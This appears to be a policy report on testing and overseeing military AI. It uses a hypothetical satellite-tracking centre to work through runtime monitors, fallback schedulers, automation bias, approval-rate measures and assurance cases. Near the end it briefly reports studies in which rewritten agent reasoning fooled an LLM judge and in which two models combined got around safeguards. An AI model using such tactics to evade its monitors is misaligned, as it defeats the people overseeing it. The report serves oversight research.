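The Department of Defense calls defining a safety boundary and testing against it in real time a significant challenge. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes several attempts to make Simplex less conservative. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs, which also avoids abrupt handovers. Blending can work for steering a vehicle, but a telescope pointed halfway between A and C may see neither.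 The centre could borrow a better idea from Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. The centre's check could send the ranking model a list of the satellites currently off limits, so that it stops recommending them.

Before letting the check block anything, the centre can run it silently for a few weeks and review what it would have stopped. After that, an officer who needs to bypass a limit should be able to suspend only that limit, for one slot, with her name and reason on record. Nobody should be able to switch off the whole check from the console, and the mechanical limits should have no bypass.

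### Keeping the fallback in practice

The classical scheduler can gradually become unusable while the learned model is working well. The catalogue grows, a software update changes the file format, and new officers arrive who have never used the old screens. After a year, the centre may still list the scheduler as its fallback even though nobody on the night shift can run it.

The centre could run one unannounced night a month on the classical scheduler and make sure every officer takes a turn. It would lose some observations, but the withdrawal test shows roughly how many. If officers miss the time limit or the scheduler loses a priority satellite, the centre should practise more often and repair whatever failed. It should also repeat the full withdrawal test when the catalogue has grown substantially, since the scheduler may not be able to handle the larger workload.

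### Who can halt a faulty model

NSPM-11's ban on companies disabling deployed AI without government approval also affects safety. Suppose the supplier learns from another customer that its latest version mistakes one satellite for another when they cross. The centre may have no other way to learn of the fault, but the supplier cannot shut down the centre's copy without approval. The ban does not stop the supplier from warning the centre, so the contract should require it to send an immediate warning, with the evidence, to a duty officer who can be reached at all hours and has the authority to withdraw the model.

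That officer may hesitate to stop a system during an operation, particularly if the fault hasn't appeared at the centre. Agreeing the response in advance would help. For example, the telescope could go back to the classical scheduler after a credible report of wrong matches, until an analyst has reviewed the report. A runtime check that the government owns and controls can also withdraw the model automatically, because no company is then disabling the model. If the supplier wants its own automatic stop, the programme needs legal advice on whether the government can approve it beforehand.

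Testers can test the whole arrangement by having the supplier send a mock fault report at two in the morning. The centre passes if the duty officer withdraws the model within 15 minutes, with the supplier's network disconnected and no help from the supplier's staff. The testers should then log in with the supplier's maintenance account and try to stop or change the model. The system should block the attempt and alert the duty officer.

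## Test whether people really decide

The tracking centre's controls let the duty officer overrule the ranking model, but they make no difference if she approves whatever it recommends. Her name would be on every command, and the log would look the same whether or not she had thought about each one. Testers therefore need to find out whether her approvals reflect her own judgement. The main threat is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence.

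### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can classify them automatically. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the system misclassified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

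Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement, and that no single cause was to blame. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had also failed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. An audit that checked only whether the crew had followed procedure would have found nothing wrong. The British inquiry, however, named Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training among the key factors, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

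Patriot was involved in two other friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq. In one, a battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). In the other, Patriot came under friendly fire after being mistaken for an enemy missile system.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines why operators trusted Patriot. In some of the incidents, the system could not fire by itself, and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Critics said training relied on rote drills rather than high-level judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews a reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, also criticised the system's displays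 and software.

These findings make automation bias a convincing part of the explanation, but they are not enough to separate its effect from those of the other causes. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards it has very little time, and nobody can repeat the events of that night with a better-trained crew or a working transponder.

### An experiment on identifying aircraft

An experiment can isolate the effect of advice. Horowitz, one of the two Council on Foreign Relations fellows who assessed NSPM-11, ran one with Lauren Kahn and published it in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

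Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more trusting without making them better at finding errors, but the researchers did not test a course. They only compared people who already differed in how much they knew about AI. The participants were also members of the public, so the results do not show how often a trained officer would accept a wrong track.

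### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The US Air Force has been testing AI tools that advise battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. It calls the experiments DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) and calls a version that links several tools MASH. In each two-week event, software teams build tools and improve them using the operators' feedback. The first took place in April 2025, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. The Air Force claimed that its tools made decisions seven times faster than people, with no more mistakes.

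The table gives the main results since then, from Air Force releases and its officers' remarks to reporters.

| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | With the tools, or the tools alone | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon system for an identified target | Three options in about 16 minutes | Ten options in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a complete course of action | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% faster | 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% of people's |
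| MASH, May 2026 | Recommend an action, match a weapon and plan the operation | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figures in the release |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and plan courses of action | No figures in the release | No figures in the release | No figures in the release |

Reported speedups vary widely even for a single experiment. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said DASH 2's software was 16 times faster. The software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options according to the times in the table, which come from Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option and arrived at 400 times faster.

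Claude also said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them than a plan to send tanks on an air mission. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time and that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing behind the experiments.

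In DASH 2, the Air Force set out to compare people working alone with people using the software. But the speed and accuracy figures it released measure the software's recommendations, not the choices people made with them. Those figures would not change if an operator picked an invalid option from a good list, or rejected every invalid option from a poor one.

The gap between 97 and 48 per cent in DASH 3 is less decisive than it looks because the comparison favoured the software. Ohlund listed several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and most participants had trained mainly for air operations. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents,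 which the company behind the best tool had converted into a form its software could use. The comparison also set the best result from several tools against the result for people in general.

The MASH result comes from one captain, who compared his team's work using the tool with the team's work a week earlier. The team had spent that week practising, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. In July 2026 Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

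None of these results shows whether operators exercised judgement. Assessing that would require data on the number of operators and trials, how often operators accepted, changed or rejected a recommendation, and how many invalid options they caught. The Air Force may have some of this data, because its 711th Human Performance Wing measured operators' performance and workload in DASH 2. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that operators' trust grew during DASH 3. But growing trust is good only if operators can still spot mistakes, and operators with automation bias would also report that their trust had grown.

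### Too many options to read

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, and one person reading them all would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked the options, so nobody had to read them all. An operator who considers only the top three may still decide well, but the software has chosen which three she considers.

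Volume has also become an issue in combat. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also cites Pentagon figures of 13,000 strikes in 38 days of the campaign, and a book's claim that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

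A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and divided the targets among themselves, they would have about 14 minutes for each one. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have less than three minutes. The published totals are evidence of the pressure on reviewers, but they don't show whether the reviewers gave in to it. They don't include how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took, what evidence they saw or how many targets they rejected. They also don't show how many of the 13,000 strikes hit targets that the software had suggested.

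### What an approval rate can show

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that people can hand over a decision without anyone choosing to. They imagine a system that continually reassigns tasks as the status of military units changes. The number of items each officer must monitor depends on the software's output rather than the number of staff, and officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. Approval becomes routine, and Richard and colleagues conclude that once officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They want testers to measure how often operators reject recommendations and record why.

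The recommendation is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that approval rates also rise as a system becomes more reliable. If the centre's model is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect officer will approve 99 per cent of its recommendations, and an officer who approves them without reading will have nearly the same rate. Near-universal approval is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the officer is really deciding.

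Written reasons help because testers can check them. Suppose an officer rejects an observation of A because its brightness has suddenly changed to match B's. That is evidence of a wrong match, whereas an officer who writes only "did not look right" may have been lucky. But if only rejections need a reason, approval becomes the easier choice on a busy night, so the software should also ask for a reason after a random tenth of approvals. Managers should not set a target for rejections, because officers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

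### A test with known errors

To tell a careful officer from a careless one, testers need to know in advance which recommendations are correct. At the tracking centre, they could prepare 200 recommendations, about 17 nights' work, and deliberately make 20 of them wrong. One might rely on a track that wrongly includes light from B. Another might rank C first because of a priority that should have expired, and a third might choose a satellite hidden by cloud that is clearly visible on the weather display.

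Experienced analysts with no time limit should first confirm that the other 180 are right and that an officer could detect each error from the information on her screen. They should leave out close calls, such as A's score of 1.27 against C's 0.92. The test should run in a simulator at the normal workload. Officers should know that the exercise may contain errors, but not how many or where.

Suppose one officer rejects 12 of the wrong recommendations and 18 of the right ones. The table compares her with three others.

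| Officer | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | Right ones rejected (of 180) | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 12 | 18 | 85% | 87% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Rejects 30 at random (average result) | 3 | 27 | 85% | 78% |
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

The selective officer and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate, although only the selective one is exercising judgement. The share of correct decisions is misleading too, because an officer who approved everything would score three percentage points higher than the selective one. Testers should report the rejection rates for wrong and right recommendations separately. The selective officer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, while the officer who rejects at random rejects 15 per cent of each.

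Whether the selective officer is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation and r the cost of rejecting a right one. She accepts 8 wrong ones and rejects 18 right ones, while the officer who approves everything accepts all 20 wrong ones. The selective officer does better if

8a + 18r < 20a, or a > 1.5r

The centre can estimate these losses from its own scores. If the software recommends A when a look at A would be worthless, approving it loses the 0.92 nats that the centre could have expected from C. Rejecting a sound recommendation of A and observing C instead loses 1.27 − 0.92 = 0.35 nats. The first loss is about 2.6 times the second, so in this example the selective officer is worth having. The ratio could be much higher for a decision to move the friendly satellite, because accepting a wrong all-clear could destroy it.

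The result also depends on how often the software is wrong. If it makes errors at a rate e, and an officer rejects a share h of wrong recommendations and a share f of right ones, she improves on approving everything when

a/r > f(1 − e) / (h e)

With e at 10 per cent this gives 1.5, as before. At 1 per cent it gives 16.5, because there are far more right recommendations for her to reject by mistake for each wrong one. At the centre's ratio of 2.6, her review of telescope assignments does more harm than good once the error rate falls below about 6 per cent. That would be a reason to let the software schedule routine observations under supervision and have her review decisions where a mistake does more harm.

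Her skill may also decline as errors become rarer. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that operators monitor a system less attentively as it becomes more reliable. A test in which one recommendation in ten is wrong could therefore make officers look more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift. At an error rate of 1 per cent, testers need 2,000 recommendations to see 20 errors. They could divide the recommendations among ten officers, but the result would then measure the staff as a whole rather than any one officer. Even in the original test, 12 detections out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 36 to 81 per cent, so testers should not rank officers on small differences.

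A low score doesn't by itself prove automation bias, because the cases may have been too hard. Testers can check by giving the same cases to other officers without any recommendation. If those officers choose the right satellite 75 per cent of the time, but officers who see the wrong recommendation do so only 45 per cent of the time, the recommendation is misleading people. If both groups score 45 per cent, the officers need better information or more training, and telling them to distrust the software would not help.

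### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Limiting how much an operator must review has the best support. Richard and colleagues cite studies showing that oversight gets worse when one person monitors several vehicles or robots under time pressure. The time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of whether a person takes over successfully, and often matters more than experience. These studies concern remote supervision rather than targeting or telescopes, but the same reasoning applies. An operator who handles 20 problems an hour has three minutes for each, which gives her a minute per option if she sees three options instead of 300. The ranking still discards the other 297, so an analyst should regularly check a random sample of them.

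Training to reduce automation bias is more popular than the evidence warrants. CSET contrasts the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, a similar system, and concludes that training and doctrine can increase or reduce automation bias. But the two services differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. CSET also describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which a trained crew stalled the aircraft after the autopilot shut off. The aircraft warned them, but many other alerts made the stall very hard to recognise. Practice on realistic errors would probably help the centre's officers more than a lecture about automation bias, and they should repeat it whenever the model changes.

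The evidence for showing alternatives is mixed. A sergeant told DefenseScoop that matching weapons across the services in DASH 2 had made him think of space and naval assets he would otherwise have overlooked. The tools often explained their rankings too, which gave battle managers more confidence, but that confidence is useful only when the ranking is right. Richard and colleagues report that more transparent displays tend to improve performance, though not consistently, and that explanations can increase over-reliance by making an answer seem more plausible. Testers should therefore measure whether the alternatives on the centre's screen improve people's choices.

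Asking for a human judgement first means the officer records her own choice before she sees the model's. The published DASH and MASH results include no test of this approach. The record then shows when the recommendation changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement. But recording a first choice takes time, and an officer may cling to a poor one. People in DASH 3 needed about 19 minutes to plan a course of action, and fewer than half of their options were viable. The centre could start by asking for a first choice in two of the night's 12 slots, selected at random.

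Volume limits and screens are much easier to change before a system enters service, which is a good reason to compare remedies on a prototype. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. This is less true of training, which the centre can change at any time.

For that comparison, testers could randomly assign officers to the ordinary screen or to one that asks for their own choice first, and give both groups the same 200 recommendations. Suppose officers with the ordinary screen reject 12 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones on average, while those who choose first reject 15 wrong ones and 30 right ones. Officers who choose first then accept three fewer wrong recommendations but reject 12 more right ones, so the change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation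 does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. On these figures, the centre should not use it for ordinary telescope slots, where the ratio is about 2.6, but might well use it before moving the friendly satellite.

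## Decide whether to field the system and keep the evidence current

The tracking centre now has test results for its software, controls and officers, and someone must decide whether those results are good enough. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which produces data under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges those data against stated criteria. The authority that decides whether to field the system is usually outside the test organisation and also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

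### From test results to a decision

Suppose the software passes every test except the one for new manoeuvres, where it loses satellite A in 9 per cent of runs against a limit of 5 per cent. The authority could send the software back, or accept the risk and record why. It could also field the software with a restriction, so that an analyst using a classical filter handles any satellite that has manoeuvred in the past month. It should not raise the limit to 10 per cent, because the limit would then no longer serve as a safeguard.

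A restriction chosen after a test needs a new test. Suppose testers drew 93 satellites at random and the software failed on four, all of them among the 20 that had recently manoeuvred. If the programme then restricted the software to satellites that hadn't recently manoeuvred, the 73 passes in that group would seem to show 95 per cent reliability with more than 97 per cent confidence. That figure is too favourable, because the programme chose the restriction after seeing where the software failed. Testing a new random sample of satellites that haven't recently manoeuvred would give a valid figure.

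### An assurance case for the telescope adviser

An assurance case sets out the basis for the decision in writing. It consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that evidence gathered in tests applies to the system in use. The centre's main claim might read:

"Until 31 January 2028, version 4.2 of the software is acceptable for advising the duty officer on where to point the centre's telescope. This applies on clear nights when one trained officer and one analyst are on shift, to satellites in near-circular low orbits whose tracks are no more than two days old and that have not manoeuvred in the past month."

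The table breaks this into smaller claims, with illustrative results.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the test matches use | Remaining doubt and its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software keeps accurate tracks | One failure among 93 satellites | Testers drew them at random from the centre's catalogue and used its own telescope | All the nights were in winter; the head of testing repeats the test by July |
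| A wrong match does not reach the commander as a collision alert | No such alert in 40 staged crossings | The crossings used real images from the same camera | An adversary might stage a harder crossing; the intelligence officer reviews this every quarter |
| The duty officer can overrule a bad recommendation | Every timed override finished within 5 minutes | Officers worked real shifts at the normal workload | Officers may become less attentive as errors become rarer; the training officer runs unannounced exercises |
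| The centre can work without the model | Ten nights on the classical scheduler | The scheduler started from the catalogue that the model had left behind | The catalogue is growing; the operations chief repeats the test when it has grown by 10 per cent |

The argument explains why each test matches how the system will be used, and it is easy to leave out. Without it, a programme could cite 93 good results from near-circular orbits to support a claim about all orbits. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance.

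Each owner needs the authority to restrict the software's use. For example, if the head of testing finds in July that short summer nights double the error, she should be able to switch the centre back to the classical scheduler without first persuading the officer who approved the purchase.

### What the tests take for granted

Most of these arguments rely on assumptions about the system under test. To identify these assumptions, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO organisations, and asked what each practice presupposes. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them. An agentic system pursues a goal through a series of steps it works out for itself, often using other software and remembering earlier sessions.

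The review excludes narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning, so its findings do not cover the centre's fixed tracking model. The last column of the table applies the same eight assumptions to that model.

| Group | Assumption | How an agentic system weakens it | Does it hold at the tracking centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the range of possible behaviour | It composes new actions as it works | Yes: each slot has four options, A, B, C or none |
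| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs to expect | It chooses which sources to consult | Partly: the image format is fixed, but the rankings affect which images arrive |
| Specifiability | Connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain tools and further agents after approval | Yes, if the contract forbids new connections |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow | Yes for unrelated satellites, but not for successive nights on the same one |
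| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes without a new version | Partly: the model is frozen, but the catalogue and the satellites change |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It can reorder its own priorities | Yes: only an officer can change a priority |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Agents pass each other text that nobody specified in advance | Partly: the connections are specified, but one wrong match corrupts every later step |
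| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene | It works faster and changes its behaviour | Only if tests with officers show it |

A fixed model therefore makes testing much easier, but the ranking still affects the data used to check it. If the software keeps ranking C last, the centre collects few images of C and has little chance of discovering that C's track is wrong. Testers should have the telescope observe a few randomly chosen satellites each week, whatever the ranking. For learned filters and schedulers with an internal memory, such as KalmanNet and VISTA, they also need to record the starting state for each test. Otherwise two runs on the same images could give different results, and nobody could trace why.

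An example from the review shows how much harder an agentic system is to test. A system that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit to a different support area. It also proposes moving the unit protecting the main attack, which would leave an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan might treat both moves as "reassign a unit" and test only one.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims that such a system behaves acceptably as a whole. They derive ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support, if the methods mature. The main ones are:

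- The system works within a stated role and set of conditions.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe series of steps even when the final answer looks right.
- Independent software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect.
- Testers know how much the behaviour varies between identical runs, so they can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

The methods for some of these are weak. Testers can use a second language model to judge an agent's steps, but in one experiment the review cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent. In another, an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models. Testing each model separately would have missed this, because each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

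The review is good evidence of what testing methods assume but weaker evidence that any particular test will mislead, because Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of systems and methods and ran no tests. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The review also identifies supervisability as an assumption but doesn't assess how to support it, because that would take experiments with people. Its ten claims would therefore leave the promise of human oversight untested.

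### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system that could strain most of these assumptions. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* calls it the second "Pace-Setting Project" in the department's AI strategy. Its software agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational networks and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* quotes Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, as saying it keeps human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

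If the agents choose which feeds to search, testers cannot specify all the inputs in advance. MeriTalk reports a plan to offer agents through a common network, so the set of connected agents may grow after the first tests. An officer who receives options within seconds may have little time to find out how the agents produced them. The public descriptions omit whether the agents remember earlier sessions or change their own priorities, so nobody outside the programme can judge how stable the system is.

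The project's status is also unclear. The CDAO website describes "development and experimentation" from campaign planning to carrying out attacks, but Stanley called Agent Network "warfighting AI at operational scale". An experiment needs approval for a limited trial, while a system in operational use needs a case like the one for the telescope adviser.

The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", according to Richard and colleagues. It could start by claiming only that one agent searches four named feeds, cannot open new connections, and attaches the source and time to every item in an option. Testers could check each part of that claim, but they could not check a claim that Agent Network gives commanders good options in every campaign.

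### When the evidence stops being valid

The centre's approval should lapse, in whole or in part, when something that the evidence depends on changes.

| Change | What the centre repeats | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | The whole test programme, with some new satellites | The old version stays in use |
| The centre installs a new camera | Tests of detection, matching and stated uncertainty | The classical filter processes the new camera's images |
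| Satellites behave in a new way, such as firing low-power thrusters for weeks | Tests on a sample of those satellites | Analysts handle them |
| The reference propagator changes | Earlier comparisons, with the old and new versions side by side | The old propagator stays in use |
| The centre cuts the night shift to one person | The timed overrides and the test with known errors | The classical scheduler runs on those nights |
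| Another unit wants to use the tracks | The assurance case and the legal review | The connection stays closed |

Repeating every test after every small change would take too much staff time. Richard and colleagues describe plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance, an approach borrowed from medical devices. For example, the centre could let engineers adjust the detection threshold by up to 5 per cent, provided the software then passes a short set of standard tests. Retraining should never be authorised in advance, because it can change the model's behaviour on any input.

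Some changes are unannounced, so the centre also has to monitor the system. One useful measure is the average d² from the comparison with the reference, which should stay close to 3. With 200 independent comparisons a month, ordinary variation alone would rarely move the monthly average outside the range of about 2.5 to 3.5.

The centre should keep those limits fixed. Suppose the average rises by 0.2 a month because the satellites are gradually changing their behaviour. A monitor that compares each month only with the one before would raise no alarm, even though the average would reach 5.4 after a year. A monitor with fixed limits would raise one in the third month. An analyst would then need new measurements to find the cause.

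The centre can also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, including its original settings and memory, and give it a sample of each week's images. If the frozen copy and the working system rank the same satellites differently, something other than the model has changed, possibly the catalogue, a setting or the memory the software has built up.

Approval should also expire on a fixed date, even if no alarm has sounded. A year is a reasonable maximum for the centre because it covers every season. If the new tests aren't finished by then, the telescope goes back to the classical scheduler unless the approving officer grants one 30-day extension and records the reason.

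Different people should be able to stop the software for different lengths of time. The duty officer can withdraw it for the night without asking anyone. The head of testing can suspend approval until somebody has explained a fault, and the senior officer who signed the approval can revoke the approval altogether. Both the senior officer and the head of testing should have to agree before the software is restored, so that one person under pressure to resume operations cannot put a faulty model back in use.

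Withdrawing the model does not undo its mistakes. If it attributed B's light to A last week, the classical scheduler will still use A's wrong track and its misleadingly small covariance. The centre should therefore record which model version made each match. After withdrawing a version, staff can remove its doubtful matches and recalculate the affected tracks from the original measurements.

### Whether the institutions can do this

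This work requires people with the time to test and the authority to refuse. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts both at risk. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. If so, the board could probably waive the requirements in the Pentagon's own test manuals. It could not waive a test required by statute, and presumably could not override the duty in NSPM-11 to assure that AI is reliable and controllable.

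The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. That target would not apply to the centre's narrow tracking model, but it might apply to a language model that explains the rankings. In 30 nights with 12 slots each, the system would make 360 live recommendations. If 1 per cent of the explanations were wrong, testers would see only three or four errors, too few to learn much about when they occur. Recorded nights and simulations could supply more cases, but only if the centre had prepared them before the model's release.

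On 1 May the department also increased the number of frontier AI companies on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that its capacity to evaluate the companies' models has not kept up, and they point out that NSPM-11 directs no funding to assurance.

The Pentagon's independent test office has shrunk as well. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that would leave the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The proposed budget cut would be in addition to this. The reductions could matter even to a small tracking centre that might never deal with the office directly, because the Director issued the AI test manual. The manual still leaves out reinforcement learning, and a smaller staff will probably take longer to add it.

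The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the department's responsible-AI work in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. It found that the department had 378 reported uses of AI by February 2026. By then, the Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

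A Pentagon council meant to help different parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told GAO that closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during those months. GAO recommended that the department give the council a written charter and address the staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed, but KJZZ reports that it had made neither change by 22 October.

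Three people cannot monitor 378 uses of AI, and the department never intended them to. GAO explains that the CDAO provides guidance, while the services and defence agencies must find the staff and expertise to follow it. The shortage therefore doesn't prevent the centre from testing its own software, but the centre should expect little outside help and budget for its own head of testing before it buys the model.

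### The cost of waiting

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment, and complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. Kane and Chaudhry also consider the removal of many non-statutory barriers long overdue. A Pentagon memo of 30 November continues the pressure for speed by giving a new command for autonomous warfare until 1 October 2027 to begin operating. None of the milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) concerns testing.

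The tracking centre can estimate the harm a delay would do. Suppose the new software would prevent the centre from losing track of two satellites a month. Three more months of testing would then mean losing track of six. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests would find a fault that would otherwise make the centre lose track of 40 satellites, the tests would prevent four losses on average, and the centre should field the software now. If the chance is 20 per cent, the tests would prevent eight, and the centre should wait. The decision changes at 15 per cent, so an honest estimate of how likely a serious fault is matters more than a general preference for speed or caution.

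However, a deadline doesn't guarantee that a system will arrive on time or that officers will use its rankings. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They also argue that rushed evaluation defeats its purpose, because operators won't trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and will work around it.

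Limited use can provide some of the software's benefit early while producing evidence about it. The centre could approve the software for a randomly chosen half of the weeks in a three-month trial and run the classical scheduler in the others. Random selection would make the comparison fairer than if officers used the software only on easy nights. Whole weeks would be better than single nights, because Monday's observations affect Tuesday's tracks.

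Using the system produces evidence only if somebody collects it. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically. The agencies agreed. At the centre, that means keeping the images, rankings, officers' choices and later measurements together so that testers can find out which recommendations were wrong.

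Learning from use works for telescope assignments, because the centre can usually recover from a wasted slot. It is a poor way to find out whether the software's collision warnings are reliable enough to use in deciding when to move the friendly satellite, because a collision could destroy the satellite the first time the software fails to warn of one.
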